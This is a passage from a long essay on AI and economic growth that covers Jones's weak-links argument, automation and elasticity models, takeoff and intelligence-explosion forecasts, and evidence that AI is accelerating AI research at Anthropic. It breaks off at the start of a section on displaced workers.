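Even if AI agents could reorganise any business within months, total output might still grow slowly, because production needs many different tasks and making some of them almost free achieves little while the others stay slow. This is probably the strongest modern argument for a gradual transition, and it doesn't depend on long waves. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) starts from the fact that average income in the United States has grown steadily, by about 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, semiconductors and the internet.

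Charles Jones is a growth economist at Stanford. According to a disclosure in Huxiu's Chinese translation of his article, he went on leave in June 2026 to work for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic approached him after he had finished the article.

The argument goes back to the economist William Baumol, who noticed that services such as teaching get more expensive as factories get more productive. Schools have to raise pay to compete with rising factory wages, but a teacher can't teach many more children than before. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones applied this to AI and suggested that the limit on growth may be "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

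Jones calls bottleneck tasks weak links. A desktop computer has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but economists are not 100 million times as productive, because they still have to decide which hypothesis to test. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists than in 2016, and they earn more. Jones attributes this to the many tasks radiologists do besides reading scans.

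### Why the gains come late

The elasticity of substitution, written *σ*, measures how easily producers can use more of one task to make up for less of another. If a task becomes 1% cheaper relative to the others, producers use *σ*% more of it relative to the others. When *σ* is zero, tasks are used in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. When *σ* is 1 or more, an unlimited supply of one task can raise output without limit. Weak links exist when *σ* is below 1. Economists call such tasks complements, and output stays finite however plentiful some of them become.

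The arithmetic is simplest when *σ* is 0.5 and all tasks are identical. Output *Y* then follows from

1/*Y* = average of 1/*X*ᵢ

where *X*ᵢ is the amount of task *i* that gets done. At the start every *X*ᵢ is 1, so *Y* is 1. Now suppose AI makes a share *s* of the tasks free and unlimited. For those tasks 1/*X*ᵢ drops to zero, while for the rest it stays at 1. The average is 1 − *s*, so output rises to 1/(1 − *s*).

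This assumes that workers displaced by automation produce nothing afterwards. If they instead spread out evenly over the remaining tasks, each one has 1/(1 − *s*) times as many workers, and its 1/*X*ᵢ falls to 1 − *s*. The average becomes (1 − *s*)², so output rises to 1/(1 − *s*)².

For other values of *σ*, output is 1/(1 − *s*) raised to the power *σ*/(1 − *σ*) if workers stay put, and to the power 1/(1 − *σ*) if they move. The table gives output as a multiple of its starting level.

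| Share of tasks that become free | *σ* = 0.5, workers stay put | *σ* = 0.5, workers move | *σ* = 0.3, workers stay put | *σ* = 0.3, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 1.35 | 2.7 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 7.2 | 720 |

The largest jumps in output come near the end because output depends on how many tasks are left to automate. With *σ* at 0.5 and workers staying put, output doubles each time the remaining tasks halve. Automating the first half of all tasks therefore doubles output, and so does going from 98% to 99% automated. If AI took over another tenth of all tasks each year, output would grow by 11% in the first year, 25% in the sixth and 100% in the ninth.

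*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) identifies human checking as the ultimate weak link and argues that even if AI did 99% of the work, the remaining 1%, essential oversight, would hold back growth. That 1% rules out unlimited output, but the table shows that output could already be seven to 10,000 times its starting level by the time AI does 99% of the work.

### Free software and free office work

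Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply the same formula to real sectors in *Past Automation and Future AI*, using each sector's share of total costs in place of *s*. Software is about 2% of American GDP. Unlimited free software would therefore raise output by about 2% if *σ* is 0.5, and by less than 1% if *σ* is 0.3, the value they prefer.

Jones and Tonetti then suppose that AI does all cognitive work for free. Workers receive about two thirds of GDP, and the paper treats half of that as pay for cognitive work, so work that accounts for a third of GDP becomes free. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks, *σ*, is 0.3, output rises by less than a fifth.

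This result is very sensitive to *σ*. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), summarizing Jones's article, gives a gain of 19% from making half of all inputs free. The formula produces that figure when *σ* is 0.2. If *σ* were 0.5, the same change would double output.

The gain is also small because displaced workers stay idle. If the office workers moved to the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, output would rise by nearly half, with *σ* still at 0.3. Many office workers would make poor electricians or nurses, at least for some years, so the true gain probably lies between a fifth and a half.

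### Two estimates for the next ten years

Two well-known estimates for the coming decade assume much smaller changes than all cognitive work becoming free. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity (TFP) by at most 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel replied with an estimate of 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times as much.

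Liang (2026), in *谁想体验一把集体失业？* ("Who wants to try mass unemployment?"), explains Acemoglu's method. The productivity gain is the share of tasks that AI affects, by value, multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks. If AI affects 5% of tasks and saves 13% of their cost, productivity rises by 0.65%, which is close to Acemoglu's figure. If it affects 20% of tasks and saves 35% of their cost, productivity rises by 7%, which is Aghion and Bunel's figure over ten years.

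According to Jones and Tonetti, Aghion and Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices. The estimated gains depend on how many tasks AI can do, how many of those it can do profitably within ten years, and how much it saves on each. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) gives two reasons for choosing low values. Firms can profitably automate only a limited share of tasks, and most evidence on savings comes from tasks that are easy for AI, so the savings on harder tasks may be smaller.

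The higher estimate looks more plausible now than it did in 2024. AI has become far cheaper, which makes it worth using for more tasks, and the executives surveyed by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues expect gains of about half a percentage point a year. But both estimates multiply a share by a saving, which works well only for fairly small changes, so neither is much of a guide to what would happen if AI could do half of all work.

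### Seventy years of automation

To estimate how much automation had contributed to past growth, Jones and Tonetti needed a record of when machines took over each task. They used an AI research tool from OpenAI to compile it. For each sector, the tool listed at least 100 essential tasks that existed in 1950, still exist, and that people could in principle do. It then estimated how far machines had taken over each task in each decade.

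According to Jones and Tonetti's draft of March 2026, machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Each year, machines took on an average of 1.7% of the tasks still done by people. At that pace, the share of tasks done by people halves about every forty years.

The draft splits productivity growth into two parts:

TFP growth = baseline + (capital's share of income) × (machines' lead)

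The machines' lead is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs. The baseline covers people's own improvement and everything else. For private business since 1950, growth of roughly 1.2 percentage points a year equals a baseline of −0.1 plus 0.35 times a machines' lead of 3.6, so almost all of the growth comes from machines.

A firm switches a task to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, so the switch saves nothing at first. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving and the worker mostly doesn't.

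Jones and Tonetti imagine that machines kept improving after 1950 but never took over another task. The tasks that machines already did would have become so cheap that capital's share of income fell almost to zero, instead of rising to 42%. Better machines would then have added hardly anything to growth. They calculate that freezing automation in 1950 would have removed 87% of TFP growth in private business between 1950 and 2023.

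The 87% depends heavily on *σ*, falling to 57% if *σ* is 0.1 and exceeding 100% if *σ* is 0.5. It depends even more on the AI tool's estimates of how quickly machines took over tasks. If the true pace was half the estimate, the machines' lead could be as small as 0.1 points, and there would be little growth to lose. In the January draft, Jones and Tonetti called these estimates the weak link in their results. That draft put the lost growth at "essentially all" of the total and the machines' lead across sectors at 5 points or more. The March version put the lead at 3 points or more. The National Bureau of Economic Research issued a further version in November 2026.

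The evidence that *σ* is below 1 is better. A chip today holds about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, but the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other tasks, firms would have spent a growing share of their money on it as it got cheaper.

The exact value is much less certain. Jones and Tonetti base their 0.3 on studies of how easily firms substitute capital for labour, most of which find values between 0.3 and 0.7. They treat these as upper limits because the estimates also include the effect of firms automating new tasks. Other models of AI and growth use higher values. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83. Even if no workers moved to other tasks, making half of all tasks free would almost triple output at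 0.61, compared with a 35% increase at 0.3.

### Two simulations

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop in which automation and research speed each other up. They run the model at two speeds.

In the first simulation, machines keep the lead of 3.6 points a year that they have had since 1950. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is just 13% above its old trend. Growth eventually approaches 19% a year, but takes well over a century to get close. Assuming that people will always have to do 3% of tasks makes no visible difference for about 75 years.

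The second simulation assumes that machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, where the lead has been 9.5 points a year. Growth starts at 4.2% in 2020, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Shortly before 2060, income becomes infinite unless some tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible in a real economy, so the date only marks when growth would run into limits that the model leaves out. In a somewhat faster version in Jones's slides from May 2026, growth reaches 13% by 2040.

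This faster path implies growth of more than 5% by 2026, but American output per hour was rising by about 2% a year at that point. If AI does bring a break with the past, the break will have started later than the simulation assumes, and the explosion would presumably come later too.

Even so, the second simulation differs greatly from the view of AI as a normal technology. In it, growth goes from ordinary to explosive in about forty years, less time than one of Perez's surges takes. Jones expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

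### Could the bottlenecks give way sooner?

Critics object first that a model fitted to slow automation will predict slow automation. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) points out that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, before general-purpose AI could have had much effect. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, adds that the model contains nothing specific to AI and that a growth economist would have recognised its basic parts ten years ago. The computer-industry simulation partly answers this objection, but it also takes its speed from past data, covering 1987 to 2017.

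The table shows how fast AI would have to take over human tasks to produce explosive growth of 30% a year, if automated tasks became free and displaced workers moved to the remaining tasks.

| | Share of remaining human tasks automated each year | Time for human tasks to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Needed if *σ* = 0.3 | 17% | 3.8 years |
| Needed if *σ* = 0.5 | 12% | 5.3 years |
| Needed if *σ* = 0.61 | 10% | 6.8 years |
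| Private business since 1950 | 1.7% | 41 years |
| Computer industry, 1987–2017 | 4.2% | 17 years |

Explosive growth would need automation to run six to ten times as fast as it has since 1950. The required pace varies by less than a factor of two across the disputed values of *σ*. Bayesian Investor, who expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, is therefore probably right to focus on the pace of automation.

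That forecast depends on robots. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that people will keep for decades include rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks are needed for growth. The main evidence is that AI can finish increasingly long computer tasks alone, and Bayesian Investor assumes this rapid progress will carry over to physical work. Jones's counterexample is the slow arrival of self-driving cars. Software for robots has improved a lot since the early trials of those cars, but we can't infer much about how soon robots will rewire houses from either AI's progress in coding or the history of one machine.

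Another objection is to the model's assumption that new ideas improve machines at every task at the same rate. Coey expects people to aim their research at the bottlenecks, because improvements there are the most profitable. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) shows mathematically how this could work when machines learn from data. If tasks are complements, capital flows to the tasks with the least data, and automation keeps advancing. This weakens the case for permanent bottlenecks, though it doesn't show how quickly the last ones would disappear.

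Firms can also redesign a process so that it no longer needs the slow task. Retail has the smallest automated share of any sector in Jones and Tonetti's data, at about half, but an online shop doesn't need a machine to tidy shelves or help customers find the right aisle. Jones and Tonetti's task lists capture this kind of change poorly because they include only tasks that existed in 1950 and still exist. The model allows for better ways of doing a task, such as replacing an ox and plough with a satellite-guided tractor, but not for tasks disappearing. Because firms can redesign processes, *σ* is probably higher over several decades than from one year to the next. As with electrification, though, redesign takes time, so this point is less helpful to critics who expect explosive growth within a few years.

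Finally, customers can switch from goods that stay expensive to goods that AI makes cheap. A family that can't afford a human tutor may be happy with an AI one. If people did this with most of their spending, the bottlenecks would matter less and less. The history of computers is evidence against this happening, because people spent most of their savings from cheaper computing on other things. AI could turn out differently, since it can do the work of a tutor or a lawyer, which faster spreadsheets couldn't.

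### What double-digit growth would need

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues found in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that experts disagree less about how fast AI will improve than about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas, for example, accept that AI capabilities are already exploding, but in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026) they call growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next ten to fifteen years. They think 4% to 5% is a more reasonable baseline.

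Moll and Imas concede that standard growth theory allows explosive growth. In practice, they argue, it would require five things at once. Automation would have to be fast and reach the whole economy. People would have to keep spending heavily on automated goods, rather than on land, energy or services they want from a human. Firms would need customers for all the extra output and enough investment to produce it. Cyberattacks using AI would have to leave most of the gain intact, and AI research would have to cause an explosion in technology.

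The five conditions are not independent, so the chance of all five can't be found by multiplying their separate chances, which at 60% each would give about 8%. Cheap, capable robots would speed up automation, relieve many shortages of physical goods and give firms a reason to invest, so a forecaster who expects such robots soon should put the combined chance much higher. The list is more useful as a checklist than as an argument for a low probability.

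Even at their baseline of 4.7% a year, the economy would double in fifteen years, about twenty years sooner than at 2%. Moll and Imas have bet publicly that growth in American GDP per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033.

The bet may be settled too early to decide the argument about weak links, because the table of free tasks shows that growth can stay moderate until shortly before it explodes. A better test is how quickly machines take over the remaining human tasks outside computing. If the pace in construction, health care and retail stays near 2% a year, the gradual forecast will hold whatever happens in software. If it passes 10% a year and keeps rising, explosive growth becomes likely for most plausible values of *σ*. Regular employer surveys could measure this pace more reliably than asking an AI tool to recall the past.

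AI's share of national income would help to test *σ*. With *σ* below 1, that share should eventually shrink as AI gets cheaper. It could rise for some years first, while firms find new uses, as the computer share did in the late 1990s. Demirer and colleagues find, in preliminary work, that a 1% price cut raises AI use by slightly more than 1%, which would keep spending on AI roughly steady as prices fall. But their figure includes customers who are only starting to use AI, so it probably overstates how easily AI can replace other inputs.

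### When one link breaks

*Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde 2026), a summary of a talk by Jones and Tonetti, suggests that a slow acceleration may give humanity time to deal with inequality, politics and the dangers of AI itself. But Jones warns that weak links could bring on some of those dangers sooner, because damage to a single essential task can do great harm.

Under the harmonic formula, a shortage in one task lowers output far more than a proportional increase in that task raises it. In an economy with 100 identical tasks and *σ* at 0.5, output rises by 1% if AI makes one task a hundred times more plentiful, but falls by half if an attacker uses AI to cut one task to a hundredth of its normal level. Real economies have backups and can often repair the damage, so actual losses would usually be smaller and shorter.

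Jones gives the examples of a criminal using an AI system with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. Such an attack could happen soon after the system existed, whereas large economic gains will come only once AI can do nearly everything else. Jones thinks this makes it easy to justify spending about $100 billion a year, or a third of 1% of GDP, on AI safety in the United States.

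## What changes when AI does research

People did the inventing throughout Kondratiev's waves, Perez's surges and seventy years of automation. Steam engines could not design better steam engines, so new technology arrived only as fast as people could think of it and test it. Predictions of a slow transition assume that people will still do the inventing. Of the assumptions behind those predictions, this is the most likely to fail for AI, because AI companies already hand much of their research to their own models.

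### The idea production function

Economists often describe research with an idea production function:

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *A*^*φ* × *R*^*λ*

*A* is the level of technology, *R* is research effort and *δ* is a constant. The exponent *λ* measures how much extra effort helps. It is 1 if twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, and lower if they duplicate one another's work. The exponent *φ* measures how past discoveries affect the next one. It is positive if they make the next one easier, and negative if they make it harder because the easy ideas have already been found.

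When people do the research, growth in ideas (*A*) settles at *λ*/(1 − *φ*) times the growth in research effort. For the economy as a whole, Jones and Tonetti set *λ* to 1 and *φ* to −2, values taken from a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. With those values, research effort has to grow by 3% for every 1% of growth in ideas, so the supply of researchers limits the pace of invention.

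AI could remove this limit, because an improvement in AI also adds to the research effort. Suppose *R* grows in proportion to *A*. Then d*A*/d*t* is proportional to *A*^(*λ* + *φ*), and the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A*^(*λ* + *φ* − 1). If *λ* + *φ* is greater than 1, each improvement makes the next one come faster, and the growth rate rises without limit. If it is less than 1, the growth rate gradually falls.

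Each doubling of *A* takes 2^(1 − *λ* − *φ*) times as long as the one before. With *λ* at 0.6 and *φ* at 0.5, this factor is 0.93. If the first doubling takes a year, all the doublings together take about 15 years, at which point *A* becomes infinite. With *λ* at 0.4, the factor is 1.07, and *A* never becomes infinite.

| *λ* + *φ* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for *A* to grow a thousandfold | Time until *A* becomes infinite |
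|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 14 years | Never |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 10 years | Never |
| 1.1 | 0.93 | 7.5 years | 15 years |
| 1.39 | 0.76 | 3.9 years | 4.2 years |

As with infinite income in the weak-links model, the dates in the last column are not literal forecasts.

Meeting the condition does not by itself make the change sudden. The first three doublings take 2.8 years in the accelerating case, with a sum of 1.1, and 3.2 years in the slowing case, with a sum of 0.9, a difference too small to detect in noisy data. If the first doubling took ten years instead of one, even the accelerating case would need 75 years for a thousandfold improvement. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth explodes when a measure of feedback exceeds 1. That measure is 2.06 in their faster simulation, yet the explosion takes about forty years because of weak links.

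A technology can also change quickly without meeting the condition. A thousandfold improvement in 14 years would transform most industries, even if each doubling took slightly longer than the last.

### Models of an AI takeoff

Tom Davidson built one of the first detailed models of this feedback in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). In his model, larger training runs produce AI that can do more tasks, including research on chips and software, and that research makes the next training runs larger and more efficient. He measured takeoff as the time between AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and AI that could do all of them. His median estimate was about three years.

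Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the wider economic argument in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023). For much of history, richer societies supported more people, who had more ideas, which made society richer. Growth sped up until rising incomes began to lower birth rates. AI workers could restore this loop, since a richer economy can always build more of them. Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections, including regulation and physical bottlenecks, and thought most of them unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that high confidence in it is not justified.

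Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) combines AI development, automation and investment. In the model, investors choose how much to spend on AI, and building faster costs more. The model can produce explosive growth, but the feedback behind that growth depends partly on chips and other equipment that take years to make.

Forethought, a research organisation where Davidson later worked, studied a loop in which AI improves only its own software. This loop is faster because a company can put a better model to work on research almost as soon as training ends. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated a chance of about 60% that fully automating AI research would compress more than three years of progress into one, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten.

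Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) model a similar case in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The group includes researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic as well as the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They assume that AI does all the research, that the number of effective researchers rises in line with software quality, and that computing power stays fixed. Their central values are 1.40 for *λ* and −0.01 for *φ*, as in the last row of the table above. They start with software efficiency doubling every 4.5 months, rather than every year as in the table, so progress becomes ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half.

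Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day, and that a model uses about half a million to do a researcher's daily work. OpenAI could therefore run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though the true number could be about ten times higher or lower. This assumes that an AI as good as a top researcher would cost no more to run than today's models.

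### Whether the feedback is strong enough

The acceleration in Chan and colleagues' example depends on the return to research, *r* = *λ*/(1 − *φ*), which exceeds 1 exactly when *λ* + *φ* does. They take their values from a 2025 study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, which has central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 in three areas of AI research. In two of those areas, though, the 90% range includes values below 1.

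These estimates are probably too high. A *λ* of 1.4 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is odd because researchers often duplicate one another's work. Computing power was growing at the same time, and the estimates of researchers' contribution probably include some of its effects. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this problem. If a third of the measured progress came from computing power, their average *r* of 1.39 would fall to 0.92, and progress would slow down instead of exploding.

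In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) count computing power as part of research effort and get a return of about 1. They then ask how much each improvement in AI must raise the productivity of AI research for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or chips. They measure AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. At current trends, tripling the efficiency of AI software raises the index by about seven points. Those seven points would have to triple research productivity too, which works out at 15% or more for each point.

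Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each point has added about 9% since coding agents appeared. Tripling efficiency would then raise research productivity by about 85%, well short of tripling it. They concluded in September 2026 that the feedback could not yet sustain an acceleration by itself, though it was getting stronger. The 9% estimate relies on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, and people can misjudge that badly.

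Progress can still speed up before the feedback reaches this threshold. The threshold is defined for a company whose staff and chips stay the same, but AI companies are adding both. More capable models also bring in revenue, which pays for more chips. This economic loop is slower because companies have to build the data centres and chip factories.

It is still unclear whether computing power is a bottleneck. Researchers have to test their ideas by training models, so a large increase in ideas could lead to a longer wait for chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated how easily researchers can replace computing power in AI research. In their main model, the two are strong substitutes, so research could continue at a faster pace without more chips. In an alternative model, which accounts for the increasing computing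 power needed for experiments at the scale of the largest AI models, extra researchers achieve almost nothing without more chips.

The alternative would matter less if researchers could learn from small experiments. They can already use small models to predict some results for much larger ones, and AI might find better ways to do this. But small experiments can be misleading, because some methods work well only at large scale.

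Training also takes time. According to Chan and colleagues, the largest runs can last three months or more. If a company had to finish one run before starting the next, it could produce about four generations of models a year, however quickly its AI could think. Even then, if each generation were twice as good as the last, *A* would grow sixteenfold in a year.

Some research tasks, such as deciding which problems are worth working on, may need people for longer. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* separates improvements that let a company run more AI researchers from those that let AI do tasks only people could do before. The distinction matters because a million extra AI researchers would help little if they all had to wait for the same human decision.

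Suppose that AI does its share of research tasks without limit, while people divide their time among the rest. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.6 between research tasks, research effort would keep pace with *A* only if the share of tasks that need people shrank by about a quarter each time *A* doubled. With the elasticity of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer, the share would have to shrink by almost two fifths.

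A rapid speed-up could also fade. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI improves the parts of a system that are easiest to test while other parts stay the same. Suppose training has two steps that each use half the computing power, and AI cuts what one of them uses to almost nothing. Overall efficiency roughly doubles, then stops improving until the other step becomes more efficient too. While a growth spurt is happening, it is hard to tell from the start of an explosion.

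### AI research at Anthropic in 2026

The best public evidence on automated research comes from Anthropic, whose *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes ways to track how much AI contributes to building its successors. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) ("Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development"), Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading a task means doing most of it from general instructions while people supervise. Claude was at least a collaborator on over 90% of the work but did none of it entirely alone.

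The 26% figure is less exact than it sounds because of how Anthropic measured it. The company collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. One version of Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate one rated how much of it AI did. Both could easily make the same mistakes. AI can also lead a quarter of the work without making research a quarter faster, if the rest of the work limits the speed.

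The trend is still very steep. If the share followed the S-curve that economists fit to the spread of technologies, it would have passed half in October 2026 and would reach 90% in February 2027. This extrapolation is risky because the remaining tasks are probably harder. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends that forecasters who expect a long wait for human-level AI rethink their assumptions once AI substantially automates more than half of AI research.

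AI is also improving at the parts of research that need judgement. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test that used difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement about the next step 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

The evaluation group METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees to find out whether AI assistance was speeding up AI progress. Lorica (2026) summarises the results in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace on well-defined tasks, and faster growth in training compute did not explain the difference. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance.

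The exact speed-up is uncertain. Different ways of analysing the tests give figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Outsiders also cannot check much of the case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

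If the pace of progress doubles, the amount researchers get done must have grown by much more. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. First, models improve through both better software and more computing power, so software alone must be improving two to three times as fast. Second, better software requires both researchers' work and experiments, which use computing power. If the two are equally important and computing power is not growing any faster, the researchers' contribution must have grown by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Third, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps ten times.

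Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Anthropic's employees informally report a twelvefold gain, which fits this estimate, but self-reports are weak evidence. The estimate also depends heavily on assuming that researchers and experiments matter equally. If researchers accounted for two thirds of software progress, doubling or tripling its pace would require only about three to five times as much work from them.

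An earlier acceleration had a different cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and linked it to reasoning models. A new training method, like the one used for these models, can speed up progress for a while without any feedback. METR also thinks that AI assistance contributed less than other factors to the speed-up of late 2025.

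METR's finding is therefore good evidence that AI now speeds up AI research, but much weaker evidence that the process will keep accelerating. Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the published version, so other researchers cannot check it.

### AI 2027 so far

The best-known scenario built on this feedback is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company uses AI to speed up its research. By early 2026 AI makes the company's software progress 50% faster, and by January 2027 three times as fast. The company automates coding in March 2027 and by the end of that year builds superintelligence, AI far better than people at every cognitive task.

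The scenario has held up well on the pace of research. Cotra estimates that Anthropic's software was improving two to three times as fast by October 2026, which is between the scenario's figures for early 2026 and January 2027 and closer to the January 2027 figure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judges that reality is several months ahead of the scenario ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement). If the low end of METR's range is right, however, Anthropic is behind the scenario.

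The AI 2027 team had become less confident in its dates, and by the end of 2025 it had moved its forecasts for full automation of coding some years later. METR's findings suggest that the team may have overcorrected, and Cotra thinks they point to much earlier dates than the team now expects.

The scenario's most important predictions are still untested. As of December 2026, its timetable puts the automation of coding three months away and superintelligence a year away. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's figures, in which Claude leads research at the company by the middle of 2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year. That would be only months later than the scenario's date for automated research.

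### From proofs to experiments

Mathematics gives the clearest evidence that AI can do original research. In November 2026, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. Two months earlier, about 10,000 OpenAI agents had taken 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026).

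These results show that AI can do more than recombine what people already know how to do. They also show how much faster thousands of agents can research one problem than a team of 10,000 mathematicians, who would spend most of the 88 hours dividing up the work.

Mathematics is unusually well suited to AI because checking a proof is cheap and needs no experiment. The first version of the Riemann proof was 17 million lines long in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Reading it at a thousand lines a day would have taken a person 47 years. Lean's own community released the *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) the day after the proof came out.

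Fast checking also helps AI learn, because a model can try a problem many times and find out at once which attempts worked. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow from broad acceleration. AI might improve very quickly at mathematics, programming and the design of AI software, where people or machines can easily check the results, but more slowly at work that matters more to the economy. For example, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would add almost nothing to economic output by itself.

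AI research falls between mathematics and the experimental sciences. Its experiments run on computers, so agents can do them without laboratories or volunteers, and a test score often shows whether an idea worked. AI research could therefore speed up a great deal even if medicine and materials science do not, although its experiments still need scarce chips and can take months.

Suppose a new drug takes two years to design and eight years to test. If AI reduced the design time to zero, the drug would arrive after eight years instead of ten, only a fifth less time. AI could have a much larger effect on the number of drugs that succeed. If one candidate in ten now succeeds and better design raised this to one in three, the same number of trials would produce more than three times as many drugs, although the first of them would still be eight years away.

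Simulations could shorten some tests, and cheap robots could run many experiments side by side. How much this helps depends on the field. A battery researcher can test thousands of small cells at once, but must wait years to learn how a cell ages unless a faster test predicts it reliably. Chan and colleagues accept that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

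Faster invention could arrive in a few fields first, as Schumpeter would have expected. In terms of the Aghion–Howitt model, the rate of innovation would rise in software and mathematics before it rose in other industries. Unlike in earlier waves, progress in the leading field, AI, also improves the researchers available to all the other fields.

### Hanson's growth modes

If AI can take over research, technological surges may be the wrong historical comparison. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a different one in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000). Hanson used estimates of world output over two million years to divide economic history into three growth modes: hunting, farming and industry. The economy grew at a roughly steady rate within each mode, but far faster in each new mode than in the one before.

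The table uses rounded versions of Hanson's figures.

| Growth mode | Time for the economy to double | Speed compared with the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 225,000 years | – |
| Farming | 900 years | 250 times |
| Industry | 15 years | 60 times |
| A new mode, if the pattern continued | Three weeks to three months | 60 to 250 times |

Even the slowest growth in the last row is far faster than explosive growth, which doubles the economy in about two and a half years. Hanson thought the data only "weakly" suggested that a new mode might appear within a century.

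Industrial growth replaced farming growth over roughly two centuries, less than a quarter of the time the farming economy took to double. If a new mode of growth replaced industry in the same fraction of the industrial doubling time, the transition would take about three years. This estimate rests on a single earlier transition, which is a very weak basis, and Hanson found that the industrial revolution was smoother than the arrival of farming.

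Hanson's data are also much worse than those for long waves. Nobody measured world output in 5000 BC, so economists estimate it from guesses about population and living standards. The same figures might fit a curve that accelerated smoothly, with no separate modes. If there have been only two transitions in two million years, a third is unlikely in any given decade without a specific reason to expect it.

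AI that does research could be such a reason. Farming let the same land feed far more people, and industry replaced muscle with machines. AI would let the economy manufacture researchers and other workers, whose numbers could never before double within a year.

Perez's five surges all took place within the industrial growth mode, so we cannot use them to judge whether research done by AI would start a new one. The railway and computer booms both depended on human inventors, so neither shows how fast an economy could change without that constraint. Hanson's history is consistent with a much more sudden break, but it does not show that AI will cause one. The evidence would be stronger if AI research kept accelerating for several years at a company that had stopped adding staff and chips.

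## Displaced workers and slow institutions

If AI speeds up invention, people will also lose their jobs sooner. In the long-wave account, workers leave declining industries for growing ones, and at the turning point governments rebuild the institutions that spread the gains. This is fairly reassuring, but both processes have taken decades.

### How Americans left the farm

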